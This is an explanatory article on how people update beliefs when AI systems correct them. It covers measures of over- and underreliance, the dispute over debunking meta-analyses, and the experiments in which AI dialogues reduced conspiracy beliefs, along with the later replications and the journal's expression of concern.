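# When people accept or reject correction from AI systems

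## What it means to accept or reject a correction from an AI

A correction is a message telling someone that a belief, answer or judgement they hold is wrong, usually with reasons. AI systems now give people such corrections. For example, someone who is 80% sure that NASA staged the Moon landings might describe the theory to a chatbot, which replies that it is false. If the person's confidence then drops to 30%, or only to 75%, they have updated, meaning they have changed a belief, or their confidence in it, after receiving new information. A radiologist whose software disputes their reading of a scan is in a similar position, as is a forecaster whose AI assistant objects to a forecast.

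A starting confidence of 80% is typical of believers in such experiments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited 2,193 American adults who held a conspiracy belief, most of whom discussed that belief with an AI. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), their average starting confidence was about 82 in one experiment and 81 in the other.

The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in reply to text. Developers train an LLM on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well how a passage continues, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can therefore write a fluent, specific rebuttal of almost anything, including true statements.

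### Four outcomes

The correction about the Moon landings is right, but some conspiracies are real. A chatbot might just as fluently tell someone that the CIA never secretly gave people LSD in the 1950s, and that correction would be wrong. Since people can accept or reject either kind of correction, there are four possible outcomes. The two good ones are accepting a right correction and rejecting a wrong one.

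| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The correction is right** | A false belief weakens | Underreliance: a false belief survives good advice |
| **The correction is wrong** | Overreliance: a true belief gives way to bad advice | A true belief survives |

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. A designer who makes every correction more persuasive reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. Whether people end up better informed then depends on how often the AI is right. A better but harder aim is for people to accept the right corrections and reject the wrong ones, which requires something in the correction to help them tell the difference.

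People also bring general attitudes towards machines, and experiments have documented two opposite ones. Algorithm aversion is choosing or trusting a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Algorithm appreciation is giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Neither attitude is simply a mistake, since aversion, for example, also protects people from bad corrections.

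The four outcomes matter for AI safety because of AI-assisted oversight, in which people check the work of AI systems with help from AI, such as critiques or fact-checks. Suppose a reviewer thinks a program written by one model is fine, but a second model reports a bug. This critique is a correction of the reviewer's judgement. If the bug is real and the reviewer rejects the correction, the program ships with the bug. If there is no bug and the reviewer accepts the correction, working code is changed unnecessarily.

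### Three explanations of why people update

When a believer does move after talking to an AI, what moved them? Costello and colleagues sort the answers into three groups.

One explanation is that people revise a belief when they meet good evidence against it, and an AI is unusually well placed to supply that evidence. Even a well-read human debunker knows only a small part of the evidence about whatever theory a stranger might name, whereas an LLM can respond to the specific reasons a believer gives.

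People may also accept a correction because of its source, deferring to the AI because they think it is more neutral, more accurate or less political than a person. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a preregistered experiment on ordinary corrections, found that readers believed a correction more when the corrector had expertise and integrity. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments that began this line of work, the researchers told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI, so deference could partly explain the results.

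The remaining explanation is the form of the interaction. A conversation with a chatbot is patient, personal and free of judgement, which may make people less defensive. It also gives them the chance to raise objections one at a time and get an answer to each. (Less flatteringly, long replies over several rounds may just wear them down.)

Why people accept a correction affects how likely they are to accept a wrong one. If they defer to the AI, they will also defer when it is wrong. People who weigh the evidence should be less likely to accept a wrong correction, at least where good evidence for it is hard to find.

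Different explanations can also hold for different people, or for one person on different days. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic persuasion experiment in which the reliability of the source swayed people when the issue mattered little to them, and the strength of the arguments swayed them when it mattered a lot. Someone idly asking a chatbot about a rumour may therefore be swayed by how reliable the chatbot seems, and a committed believer by the strength of its arguments.

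### What a bare verdict is worth

Suppose that the chatbot gives no reasons at all and replies only that the theory is false. How far should the believer move? Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat such questions with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence. The rule needs two numbers besides the starting belief. Let *h* be the chance that the AI says "false" if the claim is in fact false, and *f* the chance that it says "false" if the claim is in fact true. Then

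$$\text{posterior odds of the claim} = \text{prior odds of the claim} \times \frac{f}{h}$$

Someone who is 80% confident in a claim gives it odds of 4 to 1 in favour. Suppose they think the AI calls false claims false nine times in ten (*h* = 0.9) and true claims false one time in ten (*f* = 0.1). If the AI says the claim is false, their odds should fall to 4 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.44 to 1. That is a probability of about 31%, so they should now think the claim is probably false.

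If *f* equals *h*, the odds do not change and the belief stays at 80%. This applies to a chatbot that guesses, but also to one that someone thinks its company has set to deny every conspiracy theory, true or false. That person puts both *f* and *h* at 1, so the denial carries no information and, given their opinion of the chatbot, they are right to stay at 80%. That opinion may well be mistaken, in which case the person underrelies on the chatbot despite reasoning correctly.

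In one of the models that Collins and colleagues discuss, a listener may regard a source as "anti-reliable", meaning more likely to assert something when it is false than when it is true. For such a listener, *f* is larger than *h*, so the chatbot's denial makes the listener more confident in the belief.

The calculation so far is not quite realistic because it holds the believer's opinion of the AI fixed. A claim that sounds wrong gives the listener some reason to think less of its source. Collins and colleagues tested this with short scenarios, such as one in which a clinical nurse recommends either plenty of fluids or Valium for a severe cough. People lowered their opinion of a source after an unexpected claim, without being prompted to.

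The same paper describes a simple model in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. The values *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 then correspond to an 80% chance that the chatbot is reliable. After the verdict, belief in the theory falls from 80% to 31%, as before, but trust in the chatbot also falls, from 80% to about 62%. If someone instead gives the chatbot only a 20% chance of being reliable, their belief in the theory falls from 80% to about 73%, while their trust in the chatbot falls from 20% to 9%. The verdict has mostly lowered their trust in the chatbot, so its next bare verdict will change their belief in the theory even less.

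All this is a standard for what people should do given their opinions, and real people fall short of it. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as such a standard for an experiment in which people judged news stories while seeing an AI's credibility signal. Fully calibrated users, who knew both their own accuracy and the AI's, would have adopted the AI's prediction on every story. The participants only partly followed it.

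### Why reasons can move someone who distrusts the source

If an AI says only that a claim is false, the listener can judge the correction only by how much they trust the AI. If it also gives reasons, the listener can rely less on that trust, provided they can check the reasons. For example, someone who believes the Moon landings were faked may point out that the American flag seems to fly in the photographs although there is no wind. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, the AI replied to this that a horizontal rod along the flag's top edge held it out. The believer can look for the rod in the photograph, and if it is there, the flag no longer supports the theory, even if the chatbot is biased. Listeners can judge some other reasons without looking anything up, such as the AI's argument that a hoax would require thousands of people to keep a secret for over fifty years.

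Most people will not check most things, and when nobody checks a fact, its source matters. Hahn and colleagues argue that the effects of content and source then multiply. In two experiments, they found that a strong argument gains more from a reliable source than a weak argument does.

Reasons do seem to persuade people who distrust AI. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments in which 2,594 participants had first rated their trust in new AI technologies on a seven-point scale. Among participants whose trust was one standard deviation below average, belief still fell 10.7 points more than it did among people who had chatted with the AI about something else. Each extra point of trust added about two points to the effect, but much of the effect remained when trust was fairly low. However, the researchers ran this analysis after the fact, and somewhat low trust in "technologies like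 ChatGPT" is much milder than believing that the chatbot is part of the conspiracy.

### Whether corrections work at all

Until recently, many researchers would have expected the believer at 80% to stay there whatever the chatbot wrote. On this view, committed believers resist evidence because they reason towards the conclusion they want, distrust official sources, and take any denial as what the conspirators would say. (In terms of the formula, the believer expects the denial whether or not the theory is true, so *f* equals *h*.) Other scholars hold that people use such beliefs to show they belong to a group and were never trying to get at the truth. A stronger worry was that a correction could backfire and make people believe the false claim even more.

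The idea that corrections backfire has not held up well. Porter and Wood (2024), in *Factual corrections*, call backfire exceedingly rare and suspect it may result from study design. There is stronger evidence that conspiracy believers are hard to persuade. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found only modest reductions in conspiracy beliefs, with fact-checking and alternative explanations among the more useful methods. The AI conversations of 2024 drew so much attention because their effects were much larger.

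Researchers have disagreed about whether corrections work at all on misinformation about science. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, of the University of Pennsylvania, concluded in a meta-analysis that attempts to debunk it "were, on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was *d* = 0.11, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the null result came from pooling two different kinds of effect.

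Suppose people who never saw a false claim rate their belief in it at 20 out of 100, people who read it rate it at 60, and people who read it and then a correction rate it at 40. The correction effect is the 20 points that the correction removed, and the persistence effect is the 20 points of false belief that remain. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a minus sign and combined it with correction in a single "debunking effect", which in this example comes to zero even though the correction removed half of the false belief that the claim had created. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, and points out that nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. Simmons analysed the two effects separately in the same data and got *d* = 0.48 for correction and −0.39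 for persistence.

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend combining correction effects and persistence effects in one analysis. They count a false belief as debunked only if it is eliminated, not just weakened. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so combining them let the analysis use more of the data, and they mainly wanted to know what makes corrections more or less successful. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Researchers who study correction seem to leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little false belief persisted. The combined data look more balanced.

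The point about bias is a good reason to suspect that the correction effect alone, which they put at *d* = 0.39, is somewhat too high. The combined score is still very easy to misread. In the invented example, a correction that did nothing would leave people at 60 and score −20, yet the reply describes negative scores as a sign of backfire. A score of zero means roughly that corrections get people halfway back. Chan and Albarracín wrote to Simmons that readers should not take the result to mean that corrections have no success.

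Readers did take it that way, though how many is also disputed. Butler and colleagues found this mistake in 18 of 52 citing papers (35%), while Chan and Albarracín counted six. Much of the gap comes from papers that called *debunking* ineffective, which Chan and Albarracín excuse on the grounds that they meant the debunking effect. One of these papers describes debunking as "rarely effective at best", which few people would take to mean that corrections had worked halfway.

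Other analyses mostly favour the critics. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main result from the original data and code, but found that the effect became significant under other statistical methods. *The effectiveness of refutation text*, a separate meta-analysis of 76 studies, found that texts that refute a scientific misconception consistently do better than texts that do not. Misconceptions about science may still be harder to correct than most. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), *Debunking*, put the effect of corrections across topics at between 1.14 and 1.33, about three times the effect of refutation texts. Simmons argues against quoting any of these averages, because the studies behind them differ too much for a mean to be informative.

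The two camps agree more than their exchange suggests. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, both signed a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association that appeared two weeks later. The statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), concludes that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. One of the two papers it cites for this is the 2023 meta-analysis.

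## Measuring whether people change their minds, and whether they should

Much of the dispute over corrections of science misinformation was about how to score them, and corrections from AI raise the same problem. The right measure depends on whether someone holds a belief, makes a numerical estimate or gives a yes-or-no answer. Several popular measures also don't account for whether the AI was right.

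### Rating a belief before and after

The simplest procedure is to ask people how confident they are in a claim, from 0 to 100, then give them the correction and ask again. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, participants described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, an LLM restated it as a single statement, and participants rated that statement before and after the conversation. (Changing the order or wording of the ratings made no detectable difference.)

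If the average rating falls from 80 to 68, the correction may not have caused the whole fall, because ratings are noisy and these studies admit only people whose first rating is high. For example, someone might answer 35 half the time and 55 the other half. A study that requires a first rating of at least 50 will admit this person only when they answer 55. Their next rating will average 45, ten points lower, even though nothing has changed their mind, an effect called regression to the mean.

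Researchers allow for regression to the mean by randomly assigning some believers to a control group, who do something irrelevant between the two ratings. If the control group's rating falls from 80 to 77, researchers attribute only 9 of the 12 points to the correction. In one of Costello and colleagues' experiments, the control group chatted with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points among people who discussed the theory, so regression to the mean explains little of the result.

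Without a control group, it is hard to tell whether a conversation caused an individual's change in belief. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) looked at data from a public website where anyone could have this kind of conversation. Afterward, 61% of users were less certain of their theory, 23% were equally certain and 17% were more certain. The 17% figure doesn't show that the correction backfired, because some people would have given a higher number the second time even without the conversation. The results are also hard to interpret because about a third of those who finished withheld their data, and because the slider started at 50, so anyone who clicked straight through both times counted as uncertain and unmoved.

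A control group helps only if similar people stay in both groups. Suppose 100 people receive a correction, and 80 lower their rating by 10 points while the other 20 are annoyed and leave theirs unchanged. The average fall is 8 points. If the annoyed people quit before the second rating, the researcher will see a fall of 10. In the experiment with the control group, 5.1% of people assigned to the debunking dialogue dropped out, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Costello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with every dropout counted as unchanged, and the effect shrank only from about 13.1 points to 12.5. Even if all 18 people who left the debunking dialogue had become 20 points more confident, the effect would have shrunk by only about one more point.

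An average fall from 80 to 65 could mean that everyone fell by 15 points and still thinks the theory is probably true. It could also mean that a quarter of people fell from 80 to 20 and the rest did not move. Reporting the share of believers who crossed the midpoint of the scale, along with the average, helps distinguish these cases. In the same experiment, 23.1% of those who started above 50 ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. The share alone would also mislead, because it includes someone who goes from 51 to 49 but leaves out someone who goes from 100 to 55.

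The second rating usually comes straight after the correction, when the arguments are fresh and people haven't had time to look for counterarguments. They may later return to their old view, so researchers should ask again weeks later. In one of the 2024 conspiracy experiments, researchers contacted participants again after about 12 days, and roughly 78% of each group responded. The similar response rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have dropped out of each group.

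Asking the same question twice might itself affect the answers, for example because people want to seem consistent. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no such bias across six experiments. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this in six political survey experiments with 13,163 American adults, randomly varying whether people answered the question once or twice. Measured effects were about 20% smaller when people answered twice (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%), but the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, was about half as large.

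Asking people to rate a belief both before and after a correction usually gives a more accurate estimate than asking only afterwards, even if asking twice biases the result. Suppose the true effect is 10 points. A study that asks once might give estimates that centre on 10 with a standard error of 4, while a study of the same size that asks twice might centre on 8 with a standard error of 2. Combining the 2-point bias with the standard error gives the second study a typical error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, compared with 4 for the first. In a study so large that the standard errors were 1 and 0.5, asking once would be more accurate, with a typical error of 1 point rather than about 2.1. Researchers who study conspiracy beliefs usually have to ask twice anyway, because they need the first rating to identify believers.

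Asking people afterwards whether the correction changed their mind would be easier, but they are bad at knowing this. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, half of the people whose answers had changed said their view was about the same, and another 11% said it had moved in the opposite direction.

### How far people move towards advice

When the AI offers a number of its own, researchers can compare the person's movement with the distance they could have moved. Suppose a forecaster expects a carmaker to sell 60,000 cars, the AI predicts 100,000, and the forecaster revises the forecast to 75,000. The weight of advice is

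$$\frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}} = \frac{75 - 60}{100 - 60} = 0.375$$

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the research on human advice that this measure belongs to, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do.

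The best weight depends on how accurate the forecaster and the AI are. If they are equally accurate, and their errors are unbiased and independent, the forecaster should move halfway to the AI's estimate, for a weight of 0.5. Under the same assumptions about errors, if the AI's typical error is half the forecaster's, the best weight is 0.8. A weight of 0.375 would be too low in both cases, but too high if the AI were much less accurate than the forecaster.

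The formula works badly when the first estimate and the advice are close. If the first estimate is 60 and the advice is 62, a final answer of 65 gives a weight of 2.5. If the advice is exactly 60, the weight is undefined, so the measure misses cases in which the AI agrees with someone and makes them surer. Someone who moves away from the advice has a negative weight, such as −0.25 for a move from 60 to 50 after advice of 100. A researcher could limit every score to between 0 and 1, but this would hide the cases in which the advice backfired. Averages can also hide differences between people, since a mean of 0.375 could come from a group in which half ignored the advice and half moved three quarters of the way toward it.

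The formula is also awkward to apply to debunking, because the chatbot says the theory is false without giving a number. If "false" means 0, someone whose belief falls from 80 to 60 has given the advice a weight of 0.25, but if it means 10, the weight is 0.29.

### Whether people accepted the right corrections

For yes-or-no answers, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "switch fraction" as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the AI's. Like the weight of advice, it doesn't account for whether the AI was right.

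Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that do depend on who was right. People first answer alone, then see the AI's answer, then give a final answer. Without the first answer, nobody could tell whether a person followed the AI or had agreed with it all along. Cases in which the two agree at the start don't count, since the AI has not corrected anyone. The rates are

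$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{right corrections accepted}}{\text{all right corrections}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong corrections refused}}{\text{all wrong corrections}}$$

For example, suppose a reviewer judges whether each of 200 programs contains a bug, then sees an AI's verdict and may change their answer.

| First answers | Cases | What the reviewer does | Right in the end |
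|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | Keeps the answer | 110 |
| Reviewer wrong, AI right | 60 | Switches in 36 | 36 |
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 12 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Of the 200 cases, the reviewer working alone gets 130 right (65%) and the AI working alone gets 170 right (85%). The reviewer switches to the AI's verdict in 36 of the 60 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own in 12 of the 20 where only they are right, so both rates are 60%. Together they get 158 cases right (79%). The AI has helped the reviewer a great deal, but the company would have done better to use the AI's verdicts unreviewed.

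To see why, start from the AI's 170 right answers. The reviewer refuses 24 right corrections, which loses 24 cases, and refuses 12 wrong corrections, which gains 12. That leaves 170 − 24 + 12 = 158. So the pair beats the AI alone only if the reviewer refuses fewer right corrections than wrong ones. If there are *R* right corrections and *W* wrong ones, and the two rates are *a* (relative AI reliance) and *s* (relative self-reliance), the condition is

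$$(1 - a)R < sW$$

The example has only 20 wrong corrections, so even a reviewer who caught them all would have to reject fewer than 20 of the 60 right ones to beat the AI. That means accepting more than two thirds of the right corrections. This reviewer accepts 60% of them, so they could not beat the AI even if they caught every error. Beating the AI gets harder as it improves, because there are fewer errors to catch.

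Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The reviewer fails that standard despite improving from 65% to 79%. The standard seems too strict for settings where the AI isn't allowed to decide alone, such as much of medicine, because the improvement over the unaided person matters more there.

A higher acceptance rate is not in itself a success either. The next table compares the original reviewer with three others on the same 200 programs.

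| Reviewer | Right corrections accepted (of 60) | Wrong corrections refused (of 20) | All corrections accepted (of 80) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 12 | 44 | 79% |
| More easily persuaded | 48 | 8 | 60 | 83% |
| Accepts everything | 60 | 0 | 80 | 85% |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 48 | 16 | 52 | 87% |

The persuadable reviewer is 20 percentage points more likely to accept any correction, right or wrong. Accuracy rises only because three quarters of the corrections are right. If 20 were right and 60 wrong, the same change would get 4 more cases right and 12 more wrong. The reviewer who accepts everything always ends up with the AI's answer, and so provides no check on it. Only the last reviewer is more accurate than the AI, and they accept fewer corrections than the persuadable one.

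Real experiments can be hard to interpret in this way. Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. The highlighting raised acceptance of right corrections from 29.6% to 38.9%, while refusal of wrong ones fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that people were not simply relying on the AI more often. They may be right, but their test statistic implies a margin of error of about eight points either way on the change in refusals. The true fall could therefore be as large as ten points, which would cancel out the benefit.

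*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no detectable difference between right and wrong advice in how explanations affected whether people followed the AI, and it warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

The results also depend on which cases a study counts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used an older definition, which includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. By that definition, the original reviewer's underreliance is 14% (they rejected 24 of the AI's 170 right answers). By Schemmer and colleagues' newer definition, which counts only cases where the two first disagreed, it is 40% (24 of 60 right corrections).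 Overreliance is 60% by the older definition (the reviewer accepted 18 of the AI's 30 wrong answers) and 40% by the newer one (8 of 20 wrong corrections). The reviewer therefore looks too trusting of the AI under the older definition, even though they make both kinds of mistake at equal rates under the newer one. The newer definition is better for judging corrections, since a person who already agreed with the AI has received no correction.

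### Giving the answer the researcher wants

Participants in a debunking experiment can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. They might lower their second rating out of politeness rather than because they changed their minds. Giving the answer they think the researcher wants is called a demand effect.

Researchers have tested for demand effects by trying to create them. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis. This did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers worked only some of the time. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) likewise found that revealing the hypothesis changed what its 2,254 participants thought the study was about, but not how they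 answered. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could remove or reverse an effect by pushing participants hard in opposite directions. They found no evidence of this in four classic tasks.

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) used deliberate hints in 11 standard tasks to estimate bounds on the influence of experimenter demand. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which would be about 2 points on the belief scale of Costello and colleagues, compared with a debunking effect of 13 points. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

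These results do not fully apply to debunking. Mummolo and Peterson explain them partly by the fact that participants see only one version of a survey experiment and struggle to work out what the researcher is comparing. Participants can work out the purpose of a study much more easily when an AI has just contradicted them over several messages. Costello and colleagues found no larger effect when they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, but this may mean little because participants may have guessed it anyway.

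A better check comes from another group in the same study, who talked to an AI that called the theory false and tried to persuade them without facts or reasoned argument. These participants could see just as easily which answer was hoped for, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation. If both groups were equally eager to please, that eagerness can explain at most about 4 of the 10.9 points. But people may feel more obliged to concede to someone who has argued well, and this kind of experiment cannot separate that from real persuasion.

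Some participants may also want to frustrate the researcher. Dollman suspects the public debunking website, which invited visitors to "test your beliefs against an AI", encouraged trolling and stubbornness. Such demand effects would make corrections look weaker than they are.

### What people say and what they do

Even a sincere rating only tells us what someone believes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI were more likely to follow its recommendations, but the correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.425), and self-reported reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI. Raees and Papangelis likewise warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Researchers have to record reviewers' decisions to find out whether reviewers accept corrections that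 are right.

Beliefs about the world are harder to check against behaviour. Researchers can measure, for example, whether people share a false post, but people may share something they doubt because it is funny, or stop sharing something they still believe because a correction embarrassed them.

Behaviour may also depend on a threshold far from the midpoint of the belief scale. Suppose a parent will refuse a vaccine if they think the chance of it causing serious harm is above 10%. A correction that lowers their estimate from 80% to 30% changes their belief a lot and takes them past the midpoint, but they will still refuse the vaccine. A fall from 12% to 8% would change another parent's decision, but a study that admits only people above 50% would exclude that parent.

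## Correcting conspiracy beliefs in conversation

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had failed because they were too generic. Two people who think the US government was behind the September 11 attacks may have different reasons, and a standard rebuttal will miss many of them. An LLM can reply to the reasons each person gives, so the researchers ran two experiments to test whether this works better.

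### The 2024 experiments

*Just the Facts* later reused this study's procedure. Participants described a theory and their evidence for it, GPT-4 Turbo (an LLM from OpenAI) restated the theory in one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it 50 or more.

The survey software then randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with the AI and 40% to discuss an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. In the debunking group, the AI received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and was instructed to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. The participant and the AI exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Many of the AI's replies were hundreds of words long. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

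In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% in the debunking group and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. The first experiment opened with a long questionnaire about other conspiracy theories, which might have suggested ideas to participants, so the second left it out. Belief then fell by 19% in the debunking group and 3% in the control group, a difference of 12.3 points. Press reports usually describe the effect as a 20% drop, which is relative to the starting belief. Someone who starts at 80 and drops by 20% ends at 64, and so still thinks the theory is probably true.

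In the first experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group moved from belief to disbelief, ending below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Debunking also reduced belief in theories tied to strong political loyalties. For instance, belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election fell about 11 points more in the debunking group than in the control group.

The researchers asked participants in the first experiment to rate their theory again after 10 days and after two months. Belief had barely moved since the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of a little over 2 points either way. People who skip a follow-up may be the ones who have gone back to their old view, but even if all of them had done so, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. (The article says that 14% of participants were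 missing. A later paper by Costello and colleagues implies that about 22% missed the first follow-up, which would make the cautious estimate somewhat lower.)

Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in these fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group, although the AI had argued against only one theory per person. Belief in the theories that a participant had believed at the start fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and by 3.3 in the control group, where the fall is probably regression to the mean. Two months later, the two groups still differed by 5.3 points on those theories.

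In the second experiment, people who had discussed their theory with the AI were also more inclined to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. The researchers asked only about intentions, so it is unclear whether anyone acted on them.

### Whether the AI told the truth

The AI could have persuaded people with false claims, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 of its claims from sample conversations about 11 common kinds of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

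That is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the 128 claims were chosen at random, the real share of false claims could be as high as about 2%. In one of Costello and colleagues' later experiments, the AI made about 26 factual claims per conversation. With that many claims, a 2% error rate would put at least one false claim in about four in ten conversations.

The AI also had instructions to argue against whatever theory the participant named, and about 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret LSD programme. On average, these participants' belief in the conspiracy did not fall, and their response differed significantly from everyone else's. But there were only about two dozen of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so this is very weak evidence that people can resist a false correction.

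### The expression of concern

In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article. Such a notice alerts readers to possible problems while a journal investigates them. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two errors that the authors had reported to the journal. Their analysis code did not apply the screening criteria as the article described, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

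*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the article's public archive, has included corrected data since September 2026. The first experiment now has 748 participants instead of 774, and the second has 1,346 instead of 1,416. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 gave both ratings. The archive's summary still describes a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

Losing 4% of participants is unlikely by itself to change an average much. But *Science* does not appear to have published a correction as of early December 2026, so the original article's exact effect sizes, such as the 16.8 points, remain provisional.

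### Repeating the experiment

Several later experiments have found the same effect in new participants, and errors in the 2024 files cannot explain those results. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, though he gave no figures. These replications are especially valuable because Costello, Pennycook and Rand, with various co-authors, ran most of the others.

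The closest published replication is an experiment in *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Talking with it lowered conspiracy belief by about 13 points more than an irrelevant conversation did. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), the effect also held when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

#### Antisemitic theories

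Antisemitic conspiracy theories should be harder to correct, because they are centuries old and people who believe them often dislike Jews. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) studied 1,224 American adults, recruited in January 2025, who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Some argued about their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, and others talked to Claude about working from home. A third group read a message that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no arguments against it.

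The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than the message. The message, which was only a label, therefore lowered belief by only about 4 points more than the conversation about working from home. The dialogue had less effect on the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall.

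The participants' reasons also varied as much as the 2024 researchers had expected. Among people who believed that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% of the supporting claims were unique to one participant. Someone writing a standard rebuttal could hardly have anticipated them all.

The researchers also asked participants how favourably they viewed Jews. On average, the dialogue made no detectable difference. But among the 266 people who began with unfavourable views, it raised ratings by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control conversation. It is unclear whether this lasted, since a direct comparison of the groups a month later found no significant difference.

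Belief in the theories themselves partly recovered. In the debunking group it averaged 82 before the conversation, 67 just after and 70 a month later, so about four fifths of the initial fall remained. But the control group's ratings also fell over the month, as regression to the mean would predict, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Allowing for this, Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect remained. That is still a real change from one short conversation, but less durable than the 2024 result.

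#### The 2020 election

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 presidential election with 1,802 Republicans in total who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In one version of the dialogue, the AI tailored its information to the participant's claim, and in the other it also appealed to the participant's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than an irrelevant conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Their effects did not differ significantly.

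Denial of the election result fell most among the participants who initially denied it most strongly. Regression to the mean could explain this, unless their denial also fell the most relative to similar people in the control group.

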